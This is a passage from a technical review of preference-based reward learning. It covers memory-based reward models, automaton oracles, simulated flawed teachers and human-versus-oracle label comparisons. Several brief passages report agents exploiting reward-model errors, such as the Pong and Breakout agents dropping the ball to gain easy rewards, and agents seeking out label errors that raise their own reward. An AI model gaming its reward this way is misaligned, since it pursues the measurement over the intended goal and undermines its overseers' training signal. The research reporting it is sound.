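Before running the five tasks, Early and colleagues tried the models on short artificial sequences. In the simplest, each item consists of a value and the position of a switch, and the value counts only if the switch is on. The state-based model learned this. It failed when the items recorded only presses of the switch, so the model had to remember whether the switch was on. It also failed when each item turned a dial and the reward was the value multiplied by the dial's setting. Its squared error in the total reward on that task was 5.489, compared with 0.121 for the LSTM with the skip connection.

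The table below gives the results for the main tasks. Each cell contains the mean squared error for the return, followed by the error for the step rewards. The numbers are averages over ten training runs, except for Lunar Lander, where they are averages over the best five.

| Task | State-based network | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | LSTM with skip connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
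| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.151 / 101.8 | 7.313 / 0.263 | 0.605 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 / 0.068 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 5.307 / 0.026 |
| Key | 7.764 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.391 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 / 0.025 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 0.125 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander (rewards divided by 100; step errors in units of 10⁻⁵) | 2.297 / 7.484 | 0.416 / 120.2 | 1.223 / 9.336 | 0.501 / 7.365 |

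The square roots of these numbers give the typical error in the return. In Key, it falls from about 2.8 for the state-based network to 0.6 for the LSTM with the skip connection, where a single step in the treasure zone with the key is worth 1. In Timer, it falls from 11.4 to 0.8. Timer is especially hard for a state-based model because 20 steps in the treasure zone are worth −20 early in the episode and +20 late in it. Moving remains difficult even for the best model, with a typical error of 2.3.

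Low return error does not guarantee accurate step rewards. The embedding-space LSTM has the lowest return error in Key and Lunar Lander, but its typical error for a single step in Timer is about 10, even though true rewards in that task lie between -1 and 1. The instance-space LSTM has a milder version of the same problem. In Timer and Moving, it predicts returns much better than the state-based network does, but it predicts step rewards no better.

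Lunar Lander gives the weakest support for the claim that these models recover rewards. The step errors of the state-based network and the LSTM with the skip connection differ by much less than their standard errors. In the original reward units, both models are typically wrong by almost 0.9 per step, when the largest possible reward is 2.2. The LSTM is clearly better only at predicting the total reward.

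Training was also unreliable on this task. Many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, often because the model predicted negative rewards for some steps and offset them with excessive positive ones elsewhere. The researchers knew that the true rewards were never negative, so they changed the head's output to discourage negative predictions. This helped, but some runs still got stuck. They then kept the five runs with the lowest error in the step rewards, which they could identify only because they had the oracle's code. With human labels, a researcher could still discard runs with a high return error, which would remove most of the failed ones.

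### Giving the agent the learned memory

An accurate reward is not enough for an agent that cannot tell whether it has the key. Early and colleagues therefore use the trained reward model twice. At each step, the software updates the model's memory from the latest state and action, calculates a reward from it, and sends the agent the reward together with the ordinary state and the memory. With the memory added to the state, a standard learning algorithm works unchanged. At the start of each episode the memory returns to its initial value. (Kar and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent learns its own memory and its policy together from the rewards.)

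For comparison, the researchers trained agents on the oracle's reward, giving some the true hidden state and others only the visible state. They scored all the agents by the oracle's return. The agents without the hidden state performed poorly, even though every reward they received was correct. Among the learned models, the LSTM with the skip connection produced the best agents, with returns closest to those of agents given the oracle's reward and hidden state.

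In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with the skip-connection model even did better than those trained on the oracle. In Lunar Lander, the three LSTM models differed mostly in whether their agents learned to hover. Agents trained with any of the three learned to earn the maximum of 49 for resting on the pad. Only those trained with the skip-connection model reliably learned to take off and hover, and at their best they earned around 200 from the hover zone. Agents trained with the other two almost never earned anything there.

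The researchers' explanation is that some of the model's errors make the task easier to learn. The oracle gives the same reward everywhere in the hover zone, but the learned model gives more in the upper half, where a wobbling craft is less likely to fall out. The model also gives slightly negative rewards near the edges of the screen, where the episode ends early, and intermediate rewards along a funnel leading up from the pad. The researchers also suggest that the learned memory is easier for an agent to use than the true hidden state.

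That last effect may have a simpler cause. Timer and Lunar Lander are the only tasks in which the true hidden state is a count of steps, up to 100 and 50 respectively. In the other three, the hidden state is made up of numbers between −1 and 1, as is an LSTM's memory. Neural networks often learn badly when one input is far larger than the rest. If the agents received the counts without rescaling, as the paper's description suggests, the oracle-trained agents had a handicap unrelated to the quality of the reward. Repeating the runs with rescaled counts would show whether this explains the effect.

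In either case, an agent trained on the learned reward can outperform one trained on the true reward, giving a normalised return above 1. This means the learned reward was easier to train on, since a perfect copy of the oracle could at best have matched the true reward's return.

### The key that nobody collected

The researchers also plotted the two numbers in the trained models' memory and followed them along hand-written trajectories. For Key, the skip-connection model's memory separated into two regions, one without the key and one with it. For Timer, it moved along a curve as time passed, with a gap around step 50, when the treasure's reward changes sign.

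One of the handwritten trajectories for Key exposed a serious error. The agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. At first the model correctly predicts no reward. Then its memory drifts across the boundary into the region that represents having the key, and the model starts to predict rewards that the oracle would never give.

Early and colleagues suspect that the balancing caused this. Half of the training trajectories reached the treasure with the key, but no class covered those that reached it without the key. Trajectories with long stays in the treasure zone therefore almost always had the key, and the model learned to treat a long stay as evidence of having it. An additional class might have prevented the error, and the researchers could add one because they knew what the error was.

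The average errors in the table cannot reveal this problem, because the test trajectories come from the same collection as the training ones. An agent in training is more likely to encounter it, since the agent seeks high predicted reward and going straight to the treasure is quicker than fetching the key. The usual loop would show the labeller such behaviour, and the next batch of labels could correct the model. These experiments fitted the reward model once and collected no more labels afterwards.

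To test the effect of label errors, the researchers swapped up to half of the returns between trajectories in every task except Lunar Lander. The model with the skip connection usually remained the most accurate. On every measure except the step rewards in Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before it did as badly as the state-based network did with perfect labels. However, random swaps are a mild test because they have no pattern that a model with memory could mistake for part of the reward.

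### Preferences from an automaton

Real people usually compare clips instead of estimating returns. The instance-space design does not depend on return labels, since its predicted sums can go into the Bradley–Terry formula just as a state-based model's can. Memory-based preference models already exist. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a recent shift from state-based networks to transformers, which process whole sequences, on the grounds that human preferences are often non-Markovian.

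Comparisons contain less information than returns. Half of the trajectories in the Key dataset earn nothing, so about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs would be ties at zero. When the returns are 5 and 60, the oracle's preference shows which is larger but not by how much.

In *RLAF* (reinforcement learning from automaton feedback), Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) built an oracle that compares trajectories by their history. It uses a finite automaton whose states are the stages of the task, essentially a reward machine without the numerical rewards. In one of their tasks, Dungeon Quest, an agent on a 7 × 7 grid has to collect a key, open a chest containing a sword, pick up a shield and only then face a dragon. The automaton tracks which of these steps the agent has completed.

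To compare two trajectories, the oracle gives each a score:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s N_s(\tau) - w_d\, d(\tau).$$

*N*ₛ is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and *d* is the distance from its final position to the next subgoal. The weight *w*ₛ is much larger than *w*_d. With weights of 10 and 1, for example, an agent that has completed two subgoals and is four steps from the next scores 16. An agent that has completed one subgoal and is one step from the next scores 9, so the oracle prefers the first trajectory. The learner receives only this preference, not the scores.

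An alternative score comes from a teacher agent trained on a simpler version of the task. It adds up the average value the teacher assigned to each transition of the automaton. In Dungeon Quest, the scores of 200 trajectories had a correlation of 0.87 with the rewards the trajectories earned. The researchers also had an agent continue 50 times from the end of each of another 200 partial trajectories. It completed the task in 94% of attempts after trajectories with above-median scores and in 73% after the others. These checks on the labels support the claim that the oracle prefers trajectories closer to success.

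The reward model learns from the preferences through a ranking loss. For a preferred trajectory τₚ and a rejected one τₙ, with discounted predicted returns *R̂*, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (\hat R(\tau_p) - \hat R(\tau_n))\big).$$

It falls to zero once the preferred trajectory leads by the margin *m*, so perfect labels do not increase the reward scale without limit.

Unlike the models in the LSTM experiments, this model receives the hidden state directly as input. Its predicted reward has the form *r̂*((*s*, *q*), *a*), where *q* is the current stage of the automaton. In the Key task, this would be like telling the model at every step whether the agent has the key. The problem becomes an ordinary state-based one with a larger state, so success on it cannot show that a model can discover from preferences what it needs to remember.

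Alinejad and colleagues tested two versions of the method. The static version learns a reward once from random behaviour, and the dynamic version repeats this learning with new preferences as the agent improves. They compared both with agents trained on handwritten rewards, including a reward machine, in six environments. The dynamic version earned the most reward per step of experience in two of the four grid worlds after enough training. Both versions were competitive in the other two, and both beat all the alternatives in the two more complex environments.

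These two environments are a weak test of history dependence because their states already record the relevant history. The simulated warehouse robot's state, for example, includes whether it has the scanner, which tasks it has finished and its overall progress. The comparison with handwritten rewards is also uneven. The main handwritten reward gives 3 for a correct subgoal, −1 for one out of order, 9 for finishing properly and −0.1 per step. The automaton's preferences also depend on the distance to the next subgoal, which this reward leaves out. Some of the advantage over the handwritten reward may therefore come from this extra guidance rather than from learning by comparison. Adding a distance term to the handwritten reward would test that.

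The paper also proves that the learned policy is close to optimal for the true history-dependent objective. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learned return is within a small error of the true return for most trajectories. Preferences alone cannot guarantee this, because even error-free preferences do not determine the scale of the rewards. The proof shows that a good reward model leads to a good policy, but not how many preferences are needed to learn a good reward model.

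### Recovering the automaton from comparisons

Other methods do not need the automaton in advance. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* learns it from the agent's raw experience, without anyone defining the relevant events. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) is closer to reward modelling because its learner works mainly from comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, picks two sequences of events and queries a simulated teacher about which one has the higher value, or whether they are equal. A sequence's value is the automaton's output at the end of the sequence.

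The treasure example shows how comparisons can reveal a hidden state. Suppose the teacher prefers "key, treasure" to "treasure". Reaching the treasure has led to different values, so the automaton must be in a different state beforehand if the agent has visited the key zone. Suppose the teacher also judges "key, key, treasure" equal to "key, treasure". This is evidence that a second visit to the key zone changes nothing, so the learner can provisionally treat one visit and two visits as the same state.

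REMAP organises such comparisons in a table, with past sequences as rows and possible continuations as columns. The entries are unknowns because a comparison gives no numbers. When the teacher calls two sequences equal, REMAP merges their unknowns, so there are never more distinct unknowns than possible output values. Once the table determines a next state for every event, a constraint solver chooses values that agree with all the comparisons and builds an automaton.

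The learner then submits this automaton to the teacher. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a sequence on which it fails and the correct value for that sequence, and the process continues. Hsiung and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton and that the number of queries grows only polynomially. In tests with reward machines from two reinforcement-learning domains, the algorithm learned correct automata from consistent teachers.

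This is a much stronger result than a low prediction error, but it relies on a helpful oracle. A person can say which of two sequences is better, but cannot check an automaton against every possible sequence. One version of REMAP checks random samples instead and produces an automaton that is probably approximately correct, though the teacher still has to supply exact values for any failures found. The learner also needs a finite list of events and possible values from the start, and a few contradictory answers could leave the solver with no automaton that fits.

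### When the world has a hidden state

In all these tasks, anyone who knows the rule can work out the hidden state exactly from the past. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a harder problem, in which noisy observations give only partial information about the state of the world. The learner first models how the world changes and what observations it produces. It uses this model to calculate a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and then uses these beliefs to fit the rewards to pairwise preferences.

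A reward model without memory cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same observation, even when they lead to different beliefs. Using beliefs solves this, but a wrong model of the world gives wrong beliefs, which adds another source of error. The bound on the reward error therefore has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another that depends on the learner's model of the world, which additional comparisons do not remove.

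The bound requires that mistakes in the belief fade over time. Let κ_P measure how much the possible next states overlap when the world starts from two different states, and κ_Φ how much the observations from different states overlap. Both are at most 1, which means complete overlap. The condition is

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, then α is 0.5, and the expected belief error is at most twice the error that the imperfect model can introduce in one step. A key that the agent never loses does not meet the condition. An agent with the key still has it at the next step, and an agent elsewhere without it still lacks it. Their possible next states do not overlap, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still succeed in such cases, though this theorem cannot guarantee it.

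The approach would have another difficulty with the Key task. Zolnouri and Cayci learn their world model from recorded observations and actions, without using the preferences. The key affects only the reward, so only the preference labels show that it matters. Remembering the key would not improve the model's predictions, so nothing in this training would make it part of the belief.

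## How are simulated teachers made less perfect?

Except where Early and colleagues swapped returns between trajectories, the oracles described so far labelled everything correctly. But people press the wrong button, see no difference between two clips and forget how a clip began. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote a simulated teacher with adjustable flaws in *B-Pref*, and researchers still use it to make synthetic labels more like human ones.

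### The B-Pref teacher, step by step

Given two clips, the program goes through four stages.

1. **Skip.** If both partial returns are below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. **Tie.** If the partial returns differ by less than δ_equal, it returns the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. **Noisy choice.** Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with the probability given below.
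4. **Mistake.** With probability ε, it reverses that preference.

The probability in the third stage is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\big)}{\sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\big)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with two additions. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, from chance at β = 0 to certainty as β goes to infinity. A discount γ below 1 gives earlier steps less weight. Lee and colleagues define six standard teachers, five of which differ from the oracle in one setting each.

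| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the higher partial return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses noisily, mostly when the clips are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | δ_skip > 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal > 0 | Calls close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

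Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers, but Stoc does so mainly when the two clips have similar partial returns. It picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and about once in 22,000 answers when they differ by 10. Mistake reverses one answer in ten, however large the difference is. Stoc's error rate also depends on the scale of the rewards, so it would hardly ever err in a task that gives ten times as much reward per step.

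Lee and colleagues adjust the two thresholds to the task. Each is a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip. If a Walker averages 800 over an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 40 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 4. Earlier in training, when it averaged 200, the threshold was 1. The Equal teacher would therefore choose between clips worth 30 and 33 early in training but label them a tie later, even though the reward function stays fixed.

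### What the flaws did to the agents

Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on two walking tasks, one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot, and two tasks in which a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They used PEBBLE, the method that taught the Walker to use both legs, and an updated version of the 2017 method, and ran each combination ten times. Both methods coped fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, the Quadruped, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle.

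In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report PEBBLE's results with most of these teachers, averaged over five runs. The results are returns out of 1,000 for the walking tasks and success rates in percent for the arm tasks.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
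| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.1 |
| Hammer | 37.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 36.6 |

The Mistake column comes from a separate experiment, which used between 500 labels (for the Walker) and 20,000 (for Hammer). On the Quadruped, the return with one wrong label in ten was less than half the return with no wrong labels.

The benefit of ties and skips is less certain. In Quadruped, returns varied so much between runs that Skip's lead of 156 over the oracle is less than twice its standard error, and the differences in Hammer could easily be due to chance. The gain from ties in Walker is clearer.

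The gain probably comes from the information a tie gives about the size of a difference. Suppose one pair of clips is worth 30.1 and 30.0, and another is worth 45 and 5. The oracle prefers the first clip in each pair. If the reward model predicts equal sums within each pair, training on these labels pushes both pairs of predictions apart equally hard. Labelling the first pair a tie would instead keep its predictions equal. Choosing the Quadruped's pairs by uncertainty still helped with the Equal teacher, although this teacher labelled more of those pairs as ties than it did randomly chosen pairs.

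They also tried a standard remedy for wrong labels, replacing the 1 and 0 of each label with 0.95 and 0.05, but it barely helped.

### The Myopic teacher in numbers

With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the first 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. The weights sum to (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 9.95, so the 50 steps together count as much as about ten steps of full weight. The last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first half carries 7%.

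Suppose that in one clip a Walker earns 1 per step for 40 steps, then falls and earns nothing for the last 10. In a second clip, it lies on the ground for 40 steps, then gets up and earns 1 per step for the last 10. The oracle compares 40 with 10 and prefers the first clip, while the Myopic teacher compares 3.4 with 6.5 and prefers the second.

The Myopic teacher sums the ordinary task reward *r*(*s*, *a*) over the steps of a clip, multiplying each reward by a weight that depends only on how many steps remain. Events in the first half of a clip therefore cannot change what the second half contributes, as they could if later rewards depended on having picked up a key earlier.

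On the Quadruped, myopia lowered the return less than wrong labels did, leaving it about the same as with the oracle. This may be because the software cuts clips at arbitrary points, so the same kind of moment appears early in some clips and late in others. Over many comparisons, no kind of moment is consistently underweighted.

### Why random errors cannot stand in for history

The Mistake teacher's errors have nothing to do with what happens in the clips. Let *p* be the probability that a labeller prefers clip A to clip B before any flipping. After independent flips with probability ε, it becomes

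$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as ε is below ½, the right answer remains the more frequent one. If 30% of labels are wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 8% of the time with 11 labels of the same pair, and less than 0.01% of the time with 101. A reward model can average out these errors without seeing the same pair twice, because similar moments recur in different pairs.

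Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε, so a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many for 10% flips, 6 times for 30% and 25 times for 40%. The results of Cheng and colleagues fit this pattern. With 30% flips, doubling PEBBLE's labels raised the Walker's return from 230 to 431. With 40% flips, ten times as many labels raised it only from 498 to 555, even with their own method for filtering out errors.

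A systematic dependence on the past does not average out. Suppose the video shows whether the agent has the key, but the state records only the agent's location. Ann and Ben each compare 1,000 pairs of clips. In each pair, the agent reaches the treasure in one clip and a coin worth 4 in the other. The agent has the key in 700 of the treasure clips.

Ann values the treasure at 10 with or without the key, but gets a random 30% of her answers wrong. Ben never makes a mistake, and he values the treasure at 10 with the key and at 0 without it. Both prefer the treasure about 700 times. A state-based reward model cannot tell the treasure clips with the key from those without it, so from either person's answers it learns that the treasure's reward exceeds the coin's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

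This ranking is correct for Ann but wrong for Ben whenever the agent has no key, so in Ben's case an agent trained on it will go straight to the treasure and earn nothing. A million more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Showing each person the same pairs again would distinguish them, because Ann would contradict herself on about 42% of the pairs and Ben on none.

Noise filters can make this worse. The method of Cheng and colleagues discards labels that have a low probability under the current reward model, and reverses those with a probability below 0.001. In one of their Walker experiments, the cut-off for discarding settled at about 0.38. That cut-off would discard Ben's 300 preferences for the coin, which have a predicted probability of 0.3, and leave only the 700 labels that favour the treasure.

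Experiments confirm that where errors fall matters as well as how many there are. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses the same filter and compares random flips with errors that target particular pairs. One type of targeted error always reverses the label when the reward model predicts nearly equal returns, so asking again would produce the same wrong answer. With 30% wrong labels, a running robot called HalfCheetah earned 182 under these errors and 473 under random flips, while the Walker earned 498 under the targeted errors and 363 under random flips. At an error rate of 10%, the paper's targeted errors did more harm than random flips in 83% of cases.

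Targeted errors can also do less harm than random ones. In the same paper, a small vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, labelled clips of a cart balancing a pole. The model mislabelled 46% of pairs, but the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate. Most of the model's errors involved images that looked alike, where a wrong label does little harm.

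*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who rate text, whose condition at the time can shift their judgements. It argues that neural networks often tolerate random errors, but that training does not remove errors that lean in one direction and larger datasets do not reliably help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides a counterexample. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected its reward models for text, while random labels lowered their average accuracy from 0.80 at 25% corruption to 0.72 at 75%. A shift that moves all ratings in the same direction leaves most of their order intact, whereas Ben's rule changes the order.

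An agent in training can also seek out errors that increase its reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies models that grade their own answers. At the same overall error rate, errors tied to the model's own behaviour did much more harm than independent ones, and undeserved rewards did more harm than missing ones.

### Ratings, demonstrations and other labels

Most simulated teachers only compare clips, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates six kinds of label, all based on the task reward or on expert agents trained on that reward.

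| Label | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Sorts partial returns into ten bands of equal width, numbered 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher partial return and leaves out close pairs |
| Demonstration | Restarts the simulator from a state in the data and records the best attempt by several expert agents |
| Correction | Pairs the expert's clip with the original, provided that it earned more |
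| Description | Groups similar state–action pairs and gives the average reward of a group |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward |

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, using about 10,000 labels per kind in each of ten environments, including walking robots and driving tasks. They treated demonstrations as preferable to random behaviour. To simulate imperfect labels, they added random noise to the underlying rewards before deriving the labels, so close comparisons flipped more often than obvious ones. For demonstrations, they added noise to the states and actions instead. They warn that this may underestimate human error, which includes wrong clicks and misunderstood instructions.

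Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, and descriptions withstood noise well. They are also the labels that rely most on the state-based assumption. A description gives the reward for a kind of state and action, which is close to printing the oracle's code. Ben could not give one for "being in the treasure zone", because his answer depends on the key. The program would average his clips to 7, which is not the value of any visit to the treasure.

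Even the error-free ratings and comparisons give more weight to early steps, the reverse of the Myopic teacher, because Metz and colleagues discount each clip's rewards at the rate their expert agents use. In the driving tasks, the discount factor γ is 0.8, so the first ten steps carry about 89% of the weight. The reward model adds up its own predictions without a discount.

### Which flaws researchers simulate now

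According to Kharyal and colleagues, fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested on people other than their authors. For the rest, tests with simulated flaws are the main available evidence of how human error would affect them.

Recent papers mostly vary B-Pref's method. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train a model to pick up new tasks from a few preferences, which they sample from a Bradley–Terry model of a hidden reward. The only flaw in these labels is noisy choice, as in Stoc. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, have labellers name the type of behaviour in a clip, such as running, and simulate mistaken, "myopic" and "amnesic" labellers. Their myopic labeller gives later steps less weight, whereas B-Pref's Myopic teacher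 gives them more, as their amnesic labeller does.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts five B-Pref flaws to good-or-bad labels of single clips. For every label from its 30 simulated users, the program picks one of the five flaws at random, which changes 16% or 28% of the labels overall. A user may therefore be short-sighted about one clip and not the next, so no simulated user has a lasting bias.

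None of these flaws makes the value of a moment depend on what came before it. Cheng and colleagues' student labellers disagreed with a hand-written reward on nearly 40% of pairs, and the researchers call for simulated errors closer to those of real people.

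## How closely do human labels match a state-based oracle's?

Researchers compare human labels with an oracle's by counting how often the two agree on a pair and by comparing the returns of agents trained on each set of labels. They use both measures because a labeller who disagrees with the task reward on nearly 40% of pairs, as the students in Cheng and colleagues' study did, may still train a good agent if the disputed clips are almost equally good.

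### The first comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained eight simulated robots on 700 human comparisons each, then repeated the training with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle comparisons. Human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful, depending on the robot.

The exception was the Ant, a four-legged robot that did significantly better with human labels. Contractors were told to prefer an Ant that was standing upright or, failing that, one with a higher centre, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. This helped the Ant learn through reward shaping, in which rewards for intermediate achievements make the final goal easier to reach. The task reward's own bonus for staying upright was less useful.

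The researchers also collected 5,500 human labels for each of seven Atari video games. In most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. All these results come from one human-labelled run per task, and for two of the eight robots the labeller was one of the authors.

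The next year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) repeated the comparison on nine games with agents that began by imitating an expert player. Human labels did about as well as the oracle's in most games, better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

The researchers looked for the cause by plotting each reward model's predictions against the game score. The predictions of models trained on oracle labels mostly matched the score, so the method could learn it. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent sometimes gained reward by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the labeller penalised deaths, which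 don't affect the score, and the agent became passive.

People also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. To test the effect, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's labels. At those rates, the errors had little effect in most games but did considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller's different priorities are therefore a more likely cause than random mistakes.

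Coarse labels did not always matter over longer stretches of play. In Q\*bert, the predictions of the model trained on human labels did not reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but they still followed the score over 1,000 steps.

This comparison was not entirely even. Each game and setting again had only one human-labelled run, and people labelled new clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds of training, whereas the oracle labelled them after every round.

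### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reported a far larger test in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries, who made about 280,000 judgements of a simulated Walker learning to stand, walk or run.

Fifty people judged each pair of clips, with the same choices as the 2017 contractors, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps, with 200 pairs per round. They discarded pairs that most people couldn't judge, at most 27 in any round, and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. As in 2017, the oracle labelled a pair a tie only when both clips had exactly the same total task reward. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times.

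Human and oracle labels are most directly comparable in the first round. The agents had not yet received any information about their tasks and were identical, so people and the oracle labelled the same clips for all three tasks. In later rounds, each agent produced its own clips, so the two sets of labels described different behaviour.

The table gives normalised returns, with the figure for human labels first and the figure for oracle labels second.

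| Measure | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-round pairs given the same label | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Return after 20,000 steps on first-round labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average return up to step 190,000 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average return from step 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Independent mistakes cannot explain why the human labels differed from the oracle's on 25% to 42% of pairs. If each person had matched the oracle with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, the majority vote of 50 people would have matched it about 90% of the time. People must have departed from the task reward for reasons they shared. One such reason is that two clips looked equally good. The oracle called no ties in this round, so the agreement rate counts every human tie as a disagreement, the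 same as a preference for the opposite clip, although a tie does much less harm to a reward model.

Human labels produced better agents after the first round, but only briefly. Over the first 190,000 steps, the two sets of agents differed by no more than 0.02 on any task. The oracle's advantage appeared after the tenth and last round of labels and was by far the largest on the standing task.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labels need not agree closely to produce similar agents, and point to running, which had the lowest agreement and the smallest difference in return after the first round. This is weak support because an agent trained on the task reward is slow to learn to run, so similar returns at that stage may only mean that neither agent could run yet.

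### Ties, and behaviour close to the goal

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead of human labels to ties. The crowd had at best a weak preference on most first-round pairs and called some of them ties, while the oracle always labelled one of the pair as better. The Quadruped's better results with B-Pref's Equal teacher fit this explanation.

A second experiment does too. The researchers trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement between people, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random. For walking, the normalised returns were 0.56 with the most agreement, 0.49 with the least and 0.87 with random pairs. For standing, they were 0.55, 0.44 and 0.66. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed made these agents worse than choosing pairs at random, perhaps because it removed the close comparisons. For running, it made little difference. A more direct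 test would be to give the oracle's labels the same ties as the crowd's and see whether the human lead disappears.

They attribute the late gap to people being unable to guide an agent much further once its behaviour is close to the goal. Suppose two clips show a Walker standing, and the task reward gives them 49 and 47 points out of 50. A person sees two standing robots, while the oracle still picks the higher-scoring one, so only the oracle's labels continue to improve the agent's posture.

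This explanation fits walking and running better than standing. If people had been unable to tell the clips apart, they should have disagreed more or called more ties. Yet agreement between people rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ties became more common again for walking and running after step 110,000, but they kept falling for standing. In the last rounds for standing, people matched the oracle slightly more often than before. Also, an agent with 61% of the attainable return is not close to the goal, as measured by the task reward.

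People may have shared an idea of good standing that differed from the task reward. Alternatively, the reward model may have become inaccurate after the labels stopped. The agents trained for another 310,000 steps without anyone judging their new behaviour, and Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents can exploit errors in a reward model that no longer receives corrections. Another round of labels at step 300,000 would help distinguish these explanations.

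### Crowds and scripts on recorded behaviour

More recent comparisons mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Because the set is fixed, people can label it once and other researchers can reuse the labels.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built such a collection with about 100 paid workers who had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The team trained some agents on the workers' labels and others on labels from an error-free scripted teacher. The table shows average task-reward scores over nine datasets of three simulated robots, scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are three standard offline algorithms. The transformer is a reward model that takes earlier steps into account.

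| Algorithm | Task reward | State-based model, scripted labels | State-based model, crowd labels | Transformer, scripted labels | Transformer, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 82 | 74 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 56 |
| TD3BC | 76 | 75 | 52 | 63 | 72 |

With IQL, the source of the labels made almost no difference. With TD3BC, crowd labels did much worse under one reward model and better under the other.

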